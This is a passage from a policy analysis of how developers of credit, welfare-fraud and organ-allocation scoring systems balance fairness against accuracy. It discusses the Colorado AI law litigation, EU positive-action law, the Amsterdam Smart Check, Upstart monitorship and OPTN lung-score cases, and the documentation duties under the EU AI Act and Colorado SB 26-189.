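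The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. According to LawFuel, this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. The department argues that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The law would have required deployers to look for disparities and act on them, and the department says fear of liability would lead deployers to adjust their systems by group until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance", as the Clearinghouse quotes the complaint. The law also exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and the department says this exemption approves unequal treatment for some groups but not others.

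In its first point, the department assumes that firms would respond by adjusting results by group. Some might, but they have other ways to reduce disparities, including better data and a different group-blind model. Lawyers' Committee (2026), a civil rights organisation, also told the FTC that bias is itself a source of inaccurate outputs. Where that is true, firms can correct bias without favouring anyone, but it won't be true of every disparity. In the worked example, the scores are equally reliable in both groups and the approval rates still differ.

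The point about the exemption is harder to answer, because the exemption expressly allowed some group-based treatment. Colorado could reply that the exemption permitted such treatment without requiring it, but that would not explain why it excused discrimination in only one direction.

The court has not ruled on any of these claims. On 27 April, a magistrate judge approved an agreement that pauses enforcement. Colorado may not bring cases over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The order's wording isn't limited to xAI, and it also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

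Colorado passed a narrower law almost at once, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The new law centres on documentation and notices and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It removes many of the provisions that xAI challenged, so some or all of xAI's claims may no longer matter, as EPIC observes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The attorney general proposed rules in August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. By 16 November, the docket listed no injunction request, no amended complaint and no answer from Colorado. If xAI continues the lawsuit, it may have to focus on the disclosure duties, because the new law keeps some of them.

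### Positive action in EU law

EU law similarly distinguishes direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, from indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. But it leaves more room for *positive action*, meaning measures that favour a disadvantaged group to achieve equality in practice. The Race Equality Directive (2000), for example, lets member states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin. A private lender would need a national law that permits such measures. Germany's equal-treatment act allows them if they are suitable and proportionate.

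The EU's Court of Justice has set limits in cases about hiring and promoting women:

- In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man where women were underrepresented.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that preferred a less qualified woman.

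The lender's parity rule favours low scorers in group B over equally creditworthy people in group A, so it avoids the problem in *Abrahamsson*. But the preference is automatic, as in *Kalanke*. A lender that reviewed low scorers individually and let other facts outweigh group membership would be closer to *Marschall*. How far these employment cases apply to credit is uncertain.

A European lender could still face the opposite claim, that a neutral rule it uses disadvantages a group. Such a rule needs a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary. A lender that publishes an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity will struggle to argue that the model it uses is necessary.

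### Does secrecy help once a lawsuit begins?

Secrecy protects a US developer mainly before a lawsuit gets underway. To survive an early motion to dismiss, a claimant must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know about the adjustment. Regulators such as bank supervisors don't face this barrier, because they can examine a lender's records without suing it.

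After that stage, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a process called discovery. The lender might have to hand over its trade-off curve, the models it rejected and the emails in which staff debated them. If it objects that these are trade secrets, the judge will usually limit who may see them rather than let the lender withhold them. Communications with lawyers to get legal advice are privileged, but the underlying facts are not, so sending the penalty weight to a lawyer doesn't make it confidential. Federal credit law has a separate privilege for lenders that test themselves for discrimination. It covers tests that create new information, such as sending in people who pose as applicants, but not statistical analysis of existing loan files.

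In Europe, secrecy can count against the defendant. In *Danfoss* (1989), employees could not tell how their employer had set their wages. The Court of Justice held that once women showed they earned less than men on average, the employer had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate.

A secret file can also look worse in court than a public one. Suppose the lender rejected the second model because it doubted that the bank-account data would stay reliable. An explanation published at the time would be better evidence of that reason than one its lawyers offered after a claimant found the model in the files.

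A lender may be safest if it never looks for alternative models, because it then has no rejected model to hand over. An expert hired by the claimant could still use the lender's data to build an alternative. The law therefore adds to the risk that a duty to publish would discourage testing. A legislature could counter this by requiring developers to search for alternatives, or by limiting the use of published results as evidence against those that searched in good faith. The second option resembles the "radical transparency" schemes that Bambauer and Zarsky describe.

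## What happened when outsiders could examine the choices?

Few developers have let outsiders see how they balance fairness against other goals, so most claims about the effects of disclosure are predictions. The city of Amsterdam, the US lender Upstart and the network that allocates donated lungs in the United States are exceptions, though they differ in how much they revealed and to whom.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

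When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass a suspicious one to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

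Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age.

City staff also had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four, using results from the original model.

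| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share flagged among those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose to measure fairness by the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the share of flags that were wrong because it considered that measure too narrowly concerned with efficiency. That was the only one of the four measures on which Dutch applicants did worse. The choice affected how serious the problem looked. Non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged at 1.3 times the rate of Dutch applicants on the city's measure, but at 1.7 times the rate if the comparison covers only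 people who did not warrant investigation.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

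The city tried to correct only the bias by nationality. It reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had warranted investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to everyone else. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

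The correction made the model less fair in other respects. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and the table helps explain why. If the city had removed just enough wrongful flags to bring the non-Dutch figure down from 17.7% to 13.7%, only 27.9% of the remaining flags on non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong, even further from the Dutch figure of 39.6%. The original model was also already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and the reweighting widened that gap.

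In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also led to more investigations than before and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the 0.56 threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones.

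Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have struggled to justify a system with "enormous bias" and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

### What the register left out

Before the pilot, the City of Amsterdam described Smart Check in the Dutch government's public algorithm register. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, said that the model treated groups "more equally" than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Journalists learned far more from the documents and model versions that the city released on request.

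| | Register entry | What journalists learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness measure | Not given | Share of each group wrongly flagged |
| Adjustment | Not mentioned | Training data reweighted by nationality |
| Threshold | Not given | 0.56 |
| Results by group | Groups treated "more equally" | Error figures for eight characteristics, before and after reweighting |
| Pilot | Plans only | Reversed bias and more investigations |

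The city probably believed its statement when it wrote it, since the reweighted model had done well in tests. But readers could not tell from it that "more equally" referred to one of several conflicting measures, or that the city had adjusted the model only for nationality. The city last edited the entry in September 2025 and lists the system as out of use. The entry still includes the claim about equal treatment and the claim that the model assesses applications better than staff do. The pilot contradicted the claim about staff and gave the city good reason to doubt the one about equal treatment.

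Lighthouse Reports had requested the records in January 2023 and was surprised by how quickly the city complied. EU data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' data. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. The tests revealed the effect on parents, which the city had never examined. However, the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

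Outsiders who saw only the pilot's outcomes would have learned that the model was biased against women and Dutch nationals, but not that the city had deliberately shifted it in favour of non-Western applicants or that parents had lost out as a result.

People who knew about the reweighting could criticise it before the pilot. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that a model corrected for migration background overall could still discriminate against migrant women. A 15-member council representing welfare recipients persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 it called for the whole experiment to end. Its members considered it disproportionate to score everyone when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that no choice of fairness parameter could have answered.

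The journalists' findings appeared in June 2025, long after the pilot had ended, so they cannot have caused the city to stop it. The city stopped because of its own results, although Groot Wassink's remarks suggest that he also expected to have to defend those results in public. Caseworkers now do the screening again, even though the city's analysis found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city has promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

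### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart uses machine learning to assess applicants for consumer loans on behalf of banks and investors. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, argued that Upstart's use of education data could disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed this, but in December it agreed to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, monitor its model. The other parties to the agreement were the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation.

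Under NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), each audience saw a different amount:

- The monitor could examine Upstart's data and as much of the model as its tests required.
- The two advocacy organisations received confidential reports with the test results.
- The public received versions that left out specific results and commercially sensitive information.

Upstart agreed to pay up to $1.75 million for the work, whatever the monitor found. The organisations promised not to sue Upstart under the credit and housing discrimination laws while the agreement lasted. Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, but nobody could enforce that promise in court. If Upstart refused, the organisations could end the agreement and sue it for discrimination.

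Relman Colfax published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024. The first covered the law and the background to the dispute. The second, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), explained the monitor's methods and described a fairness rule that Upstart had set by hand before the monitoring began.

Upstart's model had grouped colleges by their students' average scores on entrance tests. Under pressure from the advocates and Congress, Upstart switched to graduates' incomes, then adjusted those incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. Suppose graduates earn an average of $40,000 at these colleges and $50,000 elsewhere. If graduates of one minority-serving college earn $44,000, which is 10% above the average for such colleges, Upstart treats it like a college elsewhere whose graduates earn $55,000, which is also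 10% above average. Outsiders could not have learned this rule from approval rates alone, nor the 80% cut-off, which excludes a college where 79% of students belong to one minority.

The monitor compared approval rates using estimates of applicants' race. If a group's impact ratio was below 0.90 and the disparity was statistically significant, the monitor looked for a fairer model. Only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90. Upstart responded that such disparities were "an industry-wide challenge" and called for similar testing of all lenders, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

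The monitor searched for alternatives by trying many combinations of Upstart's existing inputs and training settings. It ruled out any model that was meaningfully less accurate or that created a serious new disparity for another group. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) focuses on two candidates, Model 2 and Model 4.

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
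| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher (figure withheld) | At least 0.90 |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor said it would probably have recommended Model 2, which predicted defaults as well as the existing model. Model 4 did more for Black applicants but identified fewer of the borrowers who would default.

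Upstart's approval rates could have revealed the disparity, but not that a fairer model existed or who would pay for it. Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either alternative would have increased its direct revenue. Its banks and investors would have earned less and might eventually have taken their money elsewhere. (The estimates of acceptances and profit assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, which the monitor knew was not quite true.)

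The public report still leaves out information that readers need to judge the trade-off. It doesn't give the exact impact ratios, so nobody outside the agreement can tell how much Model 2 would have helped Black applicants. It also omits the existing model's error score and the details of how Upstart calculates it, so readers can't tell whether 4.8 points is a 1% or a 10% increase in error.

Upstart never had to decide whether to adopt Model 2, because it had updated its own model before the monitor finished the analysis. The monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future models instead.

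### How much accuracy may a fairer model lose?

That recommendation led to an impasse. Relman Colfax's fourth report (2024) explains that the two sides could not agree on when a fairer model is accurate enough for Upstart's business, a question that matters in law as well. The monitor's argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows exactly how accurate a model will be on new applicants.
2. Tests on five portions of Upstart's data put the uncertainty in the existing model's average error at about 10 points in either direction.
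3. By using the model, Upstart accepted that its error might fall anywhere in that range.
4. A fairer model whose average error falls within the range therefore meets Upstart's needs as well as the existing one does.

The monitor also compared a baseline model with a fairer alternative on loans from different periods. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. The alternative did better than the baseline on two of the five portions of the later data. The monitor treated this result with caution because it had used data from after the training period to choose the alternative's inputs.

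Upstart objected that the monitor was making the wrong comparison. Suppose the existing model has errors of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five portions of data, for an average of 500 and a standard error of about 7. If a fairer model's error is five points higher on every portion, its average is 505. The monitor would accept this model because 505 is within 7 points of 500. Upstart would compare the two models on each portion, find the same five-point difference every time, and conclude that the fairer model is reliably worse.

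Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another. Some portions of data are harder for both models to predict, and comparing the models directly cancels out that shared variation. But a reliable difference can still be too small to matter, which was the monitor's main point. A fairer model usually has a slightly higher error, so the monitor warned that if any measurable loss of accuracy is unacceptable, even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing".

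The monitor's range is not a good measure of how lost accuracy affects borrowers and investors either, because it depends on how much testing the lender does. With 15 test results instead of five, the monitor calculated a range of about 5 points instead of 10. Model 2 falls within both ranges, but only just within the narrower one. More testing would have reduced the accuracy that Upstart was expected to give up, even though the effect of a given loss would have been the same.

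A limit based on profits, defaults or loans would avoid this problem. Because updates are expensive, Upstart typically replaces a model only if the new one reduces the error by at least one point. The same figure could serve as a tolerance for fairer models. Upstart would then have to accept a fairer model that raised the error by less than one point, though it could still reject Model 2.

Both sides defended their positions in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024). Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, cited the subprime mortgage crisis as a warning against lending without enough regard for repayment. Stephen Hayes of Relman Colfax answered that models perform differently in use than in tests. He thought a lender was probably fooling itself if it believed that half a percentage point in a test would decide whether it made a profit.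 Kareem Saleh, whose company FairPlay AI tests lending models, thought reasonable people could disagree.

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations. It began searching for fairer models whenever a group's impact ratio fell below 0.90, and it tightened its limits on inputs that could reveal an applicant was 62 or older. It also developed its own search method but, because of the cost, planned to use it for most disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80. In a joint statement with the advocacy organisations, Upstart (2024) maintained that its measures achieve the same fairness objectives as the monitor's, but the monitor did not verify this.

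The reports made public one important fairness parameter, the amount of accuracy Upstart will give up for a fairer model. Upstart will accept no statistically detectable loss. It kept this limit after the reports were published, and the agreement gave the advocates no way to make Upstart change it. The monitor also knows of other companies that have used the reports to improve their own testing, which suggests that developers can learn from each other's choices. However, the monitor wrote the reports and does not name the companies.

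### Public weights for lung transplants

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States, publishes its value judgements in full. Since March 2023, it has ranked lung transplant candidates by a score of up to 100 points. Lungs were the first organ for which a single score replaced fixed geographic boundaries, a change OPTN (2021) had proposed. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights and a later revision.

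| Part of the score | Original weight | Revised weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biology (blood type, antibodies and height) | 15 | 14.17 |
| Access (priority for children and past living donors) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Efficiency (distance from the donor hospital) | 10 | 15 |

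The biology points are fairness parameters because they compensate candidates whose bodies can accept lungs from fewer donors. Under the original weights, for instance, a candidate with blood type O could receive 5 points for blood type, while a candidate with type AB received none.

OPTN involved people beyond its technical staff in setting the weights. Valapour describes several rounds of "revealed preference" exercises, which infer people's priorities from the choices they make. These led to weights of 15% for biology and 20% for access. OPTN's lung committee then asked for more analysis of how different weights for urgency, survival and efficiency would affect patients. The final score gave access 25%.

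The committee published its proposal for public comment in Miller's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, which included a section on the weights. Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) describes an online dashboard where users could change the weights, see how the ranking changed and compare two candidates. The dashboard is the closest real equivalent to publishing a trade-off curve that readers can explore.

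OPTN has since changed the score twice. In September 2023, six months after the launch, it revised the points for blood type. According to Neeraj Sinha, who later commented on the policy, transplant rates for type O candidates had fallen unexpectedly because the original simulations underestimated the effect of the new rules.

The second change was more controversial. The Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, had found that organisations were increasingly offering lungs to patients out of ranking order. The increase coincided with the introduction of the new score. In November 2025, OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight for efficiency from 10% to 15% and cut the others proportionally. It hoped that shorter distances would simplify the process and persuade organisations to follow the ranking. The new weights applied from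 May 2026 and will expire after 12 months unless the board adopts them permanently.

### What can readers do with the weights?

The increase from 10% to 15% understates the effect, because OPTN also changed how quickly candidates lose points with distance. Since OPTN publishes the formulas, anyone can calculate the difference. Under the old formula, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor hospital received 2.8 fewer points than a candidate at that hospital. Under the new one, the gap is 11.25 points, about four times as large.

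Consider two candidates who differ only in their urgency and their distance from the donor. Without a transplant, the nearby candidate can expect to survive for 292 days of the coming year, and the distant candidate for 73 days. The published formulas give these scores:

| | Urgency and efficiency points, old rules | Urgency and efficiency points, new rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearby candidate, 292 days | 10.9 | 15.9 |
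| Distant candidate, 73 days | 19.8 | 15.7 |

The distant candidate used to rank well ahead and now ranks just behind. A list of which lungs each patient received would not have shown this change as clearly, because real candidates differ in many ways at once.

To understand how a system balances its goals, a reader needs the formulas as well as the weights. OPTN gives equal weight to urgency and survival after a transplant, but it converts them into points differently. A candidate who can expect to survive half of the coming year without a transplant receives one-sixth of the urgency points, while one who can expect to survive half of the five years after a transplant receives half of the survival points.

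Critics used this information to post specific objections on OPTN's public comment page. Two directors of the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital argued that the revision could harm older patients with scarred lungs, who may need donors from farther away. Sinha objected to cutting the points for blood type after OPTN had increased them to correct an earlier mistake. He suggested taking the extra points for efficiency from the priority for children instead. People can propose such changes only when they know how many points each part of the score carries.

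Commenters also objected to how OPTN made the decision. Several said the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change, and one patient cited a letter from 17 patient groups objecting that there had been no public comment beforehand. According to the letter, early modelling suggested more high-risk patients would die while waiting. Sinha added that OPTN had taken almost six months to apply its "emergency" measure. The public could see the new weights in detail but had no formal say until after the board voted.

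Publishing the weights has not made the system unworkable. RT, a respiratory care trade publication, reports research showing that fewer patients died or came off the waiting list under the new score. The most urgent 5% of patients were three times less likely to die waiting than under the system used before 2017. The research compares entire allocation systems, so it can't show whether publishing the weights contributed. The rise in out-of-order offers is a serious problem, but organisations could bypass a secret ranking too.

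Sinha argues that doctors refer patients later when they see that only the sickest gain priority, which leaves patients weaker by the time they receive a transplant. Publicity could make this problem worse, though doctors might notice the pattern without reading the formula. Sinha offers this as an explanation, without measurements. If he is right, OPTN would have to change the incentives, since hiding the weights would not remove them.

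The lung score shows that a large decision system can operate with its value weights in public, but a private lender that published group-specific adjustments would risk losing business or being sued. OPTN has no competitors that could copy its score, and its points for blood type don't expose it to the legal claims that a lender could face for favouring a racial group.

### Why three cases can't settle the question

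The developers in these cases had unusual reasons to cooperate. Amsterdam released its records when it was confident it had built a fair model. In other investigations, Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to obtain similar material. Upstart accepted a monitor under pressure from advocates and senators, and in return two likely opponents promised not to sue. Developers that are less confident, or under less pressure, might respond to disclosure differently.

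None of the cases has a comparison group, so nobody knows what weights OPTN would have chosen in private, or whether Upstart would have improved its testing without a monitor. Amsterdam's case is especially hard to interpret because publicity, political pressure and the poor pilot results all pointed towards the same decision.

The cases also do little to test the main fears about publication. Upstart withheld the figures that would have been most useful to rivals and claimants, and Amsterdam's full results became public only after the city had abandoned the model.

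In Amsterdam, officials ran tests on confidential data for journalists, who could then examine a model without receiving anyone's personal records. This one case is enough to show that data protection law is not always a sufficient reason to refuse outside testing. But the journalists depended on the officials' willingness to run the tests.

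## What do documentation and disclosure laws require?

Most developers will never have a monitor like Upstart's or release their models to journalists as Amsterdam did, so what outsiders learn about their fairness choices depends mainly on which records the law requires and who may read them. The laws can be compared by whether developers must record the choice, whether they must record their reasons, and who may read the record. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a full record, but the public will not see most of it. Public bodies in Canada and the UK must publish more about their systems, though not necessarily their fairness parameters.

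### The EU's technical file

The AI Act (2024) sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include most software that scores people for credit, screens job applicants or helps decide who gets public benefits. The Act calls the developer a "provider", and a bank that builds a credit model for its own use counts as one. Before releasing the system, the provider has to write a technical file, whose required contents appear in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. Under point 2(b), the file must describe, among other things:

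- the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the groups of people concerned;
- what the provider designed the system to optimise;
- how the different parameters matter;
- any trade-offs in the technical solutions that the provider adopted to meet the Act's main requirements.

Suppose the lender in the worked example trains its model to minimise the error rate plus λ times the approval gap. The gap is part of what the system optimises, so the lender has to mention it in the file. It is less clear that the lender has to state the value of λ, because the annex doesn't define "parameters" and the word could refer to the model's inputs. But a penalty that can add 200 loans for group B seems clearly to be a key design choice, and the lender has to give reasons for those.

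The same point applies to choices made for reasons other than fairness. If the lender assumes that a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, its impact ratio drops to 0.60. That assumption belongs in the file too, as part of what the system optimises.

### Does "trade-off" include fairness against accuracy?

The annex doesn't mention fairness in its clause on trade-offs. The clause covers only the solutions adopted to comply with one part of the Act, Chapter III, Section 2, so the answer depends on what that part requires:

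1. It requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.
2. It also requires providers to look for biases in their data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them.
3. A provider that reduces such a bias at some cost in accuracy is trading one requirement against the other.
4. It therefore has to record the decision.

This reading clearly covers a provider that reweights its training data, as Amsterdam did. Separate cut-offs for groups A and B are a harder case, because they change the lender's decisions, not its data. But the same part of the Act requires providers to manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The clause should therefore apply if the lender sets the cut-offs to reduce that risk. It may not apply if the lender has another reason, such as winning more customers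 in group B, although the cut-offs would still be a key design choice.

A lender that makes no adjustment can argue that it adopted no solution and so has no trade-off to record. Point 2(b) also seems to leave out rejected alternatives. For example, it doesn't clearly require the lender to mention its fairer and equally accurate second model. The phrase "any possible trade-off" might support a wider reading, though. The duty doesn't apply until December 2027, so authorities have not yet had to enforce it.

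Other parts of the annex partly fill these gaps. The file must include the metrics that the provider used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, with dated and signed test reports. It must also give the system's accuracy for the groups on which the provider intends it to be used. These duties apply whether or not the provider adjusted anything. However, the annex doesn't say which fairness measure to use, and the choice can change the conclusion about whether the system is fair.

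| Rule | Accuracy in group A | Accuracy in group B | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | 78% | 72% | 0.75 |
| Parity in approvals | 78% | 68% | 1.00 |

An official who looked only at accuracy by group would conclude that parity had made the lender less fair, since the gap grows from six points to ten, while one who looked at approval rates would conclude the opposite. The file is therefore useful only if the provider explains why it chose its measure. Annex IV requires providers to explain why their *performance* metrics suit the system, and a regulator could reasonably expect them to do the same for fairness metrics.

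### Who can read the file?

The provider has to keep the file for ten years and show it on request to national authorities and to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators. All of them have to keep trade secrets confidential. For most high-risk systems, including credit scores and hiring tools, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the file first. A provider could therefore write down its reasons in full without anyone outside the firm ever reading them. That would not meet Bambauer and Zarsky's "fair enough" standard, which requires at least one competent outside reader.

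Deployers receive a different document, the instructions for use. These must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for specific groups. An employer that buys a hiring tool may learn from them that the tool is less accurate for older applicants. The Act doesn't expressly require the vendor to say that it could have narrowed the difference, or what trade-offs that would have involved.

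The public can look up each system in an EU database, where the provider has to enter its purpose, a brief description of its inputs and operating logic, and the instructions for use. Providers of systems for policing and migration don't have to publish the instructions. The instructions include figures on how a system performs for different groups only if the provider considers it appropriate. The reasons for the design are kept in the technical file, which is not published.

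Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and lenders that score people's credit must assess how it could affect fundamental rights and send the results to the authorities. Public bodies must also put a summary in the database, so a benefits agency would publish something about the risk of discrimination, while a bank would not.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in credit and employment. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready.

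The delay is longer for systems already in use. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system on the market before the new date has to comply only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. A vendor could release a credit model in November 2027 and sell it for years without writing an Annex IV file. It would also have a reason to avoid major changes that reduce a disparity, since they might bring the whole system under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified.

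The amendment lets more companies use a simplified technical file. Small and medium-sized companies already could, and now companies with fewer than 750 employees can too if their annual turnover is at most €150 million or their balance sheet is at most €129 million. How much these companies will write about their trade-offs depends on what the simplified form requires.

In other respects, the amendment helps people who want to examine fairness choices. A provider that decides its system is not really high-risk still has to register it publicly. The European Commission had proposed dropping this duty, but Cooley reports that legislators kept it in a simpler form.

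The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also now lets more developers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. It gives the example of risk-scoring tools that could effectively shut some groups out of public services. A lender with ethnicity data could use it to calculate its impact ratio instead of guessing applicants' ethnicity from their names. However, Orrick points out that the change doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

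### Colorado's two acts

The 2024 Colorado law that xAI sued to block would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and three disclosure requirements. Developers would have had to tell deployers how they had tested their systems for discrimination and what they had done to reduce it. Deployers would have had to write annual impact assessments, which the attorney general could demand. Both would have had to publish a statement on their websites about how they managed the risk of discrimination.

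The state repealed these provisions before they took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments among the elements the replacement omits. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

| | 2024 act (repealed) | SB 26-189 |
| --- | --- | --- |
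| Developer tells deployers | How it tested for discrimination and what it did to reduce it | Intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and risks, instructions |
| Deployer records | Yearly impact assessment, including the risk of discrimination and steps to reduce it | Whatever is reasonably necessary to show compliance |
| Public learns | In general terms, how the company manages the risk of discrimination | That the deployer uses an automated system |

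Even the 2024 act would not have required the lender to publish its ratio of 0.80 or the accuracy it gave up. A website statement such as "we test our models regularly and correct disparities" might have been enough. But a deployer would have had to record the steps it took against discrimination, including an adjustment to group B's cut-off.

SB 26-189 can leave the fairness choice undocumented, because the list of documents that developers must give deployers doesn't mention discrimination. A vendor that knows its model has an impact ratio of 0.75 arguably has to report this as a known risk, but a vendor that never tested for disparities has nothing to report. The law therefore gives vendors a reason not to test, and a duty to publish might do the same.

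The lender in the example might owe no developer documentation. Under the new act, a company isn't a developer if it builds a system for internal use and doesn't make it available to anyone else. A bank that builds its own credit model and uses it on applicants seems to fit that description. It would still have a deployer's duties, such as notifying applicants and keeping records for three years. In the EU, the same bank would have to write the full technical file.

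### Changes to parameters and default settings

SB 26-189 does cover fairness parameters in one situation, when a developer changes them. Developers must notify deployers of each *material update*, which the act defines to include changes to "model parameters" and "default settings". A change counts only if the developer knows, or should know, that it is likely to materially affect the system's outputs, performance, or stated use.

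Suppose the lender buys its model from a vendor that uses the λ penalty. The vendor would have to notify the lender if it raised λ from 0.09 to 0.11, because that would add 200 approvals in group B, but not if it raised λ from 0.11 to 5, because that would change no decisions. It is sensible to base notification on the effect on decisions, since the same change in a penalty weight can have a large effect or none.

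But the act doesn't require the notice to give the old and new values or the reason for the change. It also doesn't require the vendor to disclose the initial value. A vendor can therefore set λ to 0.02 without disclosing it, but has to announce an update if it later raises λ to reduce a disparity.

Vendors may announce updates in public release notes, as long as they also tell each deployer directly. A refused applicant can ask for the system's name and version number, and the applicant or a journalist could then check the release notes for recent changes to that version. Vendors can prevent this by sending only private notices. They must keep their notices and change logs for at least three years, so the attorney general can examine them in an investigation.

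Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so a deployer that receives poor documentation can't sue the vendor under the act. But the deployer has a financial reason to insist on better documentation. If an applicant wins a discrimination case under Colorado law, the act divides fault between the developer and the deployer, and it voids contract terms that would shift one company's share to the other. An employer that could be liable for a vendor's scores might reasonably refuse to buy them without seeing how the vendor tested and adjusted them.

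### Trade secrets and the attorney general's draft rules

The act lets developers withhold trade secrets from deployers if they say they have done so. In August 2026, the attorney general proposed tighter conditions in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Under that draft, a developer would have to name its legal authority for withholding the information and find another way to give the deployer enough to satisfy the act. For example, a vendor that considered λ a trade secret could describe the penalty's effect on approvals without giving λ's value.

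The draft also required developers to explain, where appropriate, how a deployer can identify the main factors behind a score and adjust the system. If the vendor's software lets customers choose the strength of a fairness penalty, these instructions should reveal that the choice exists, but they need not explain how the vendor chose the default. The draft's rule on developers did not require them to disclose a fairness measure, results by group or the trade-offs of an adjustment.

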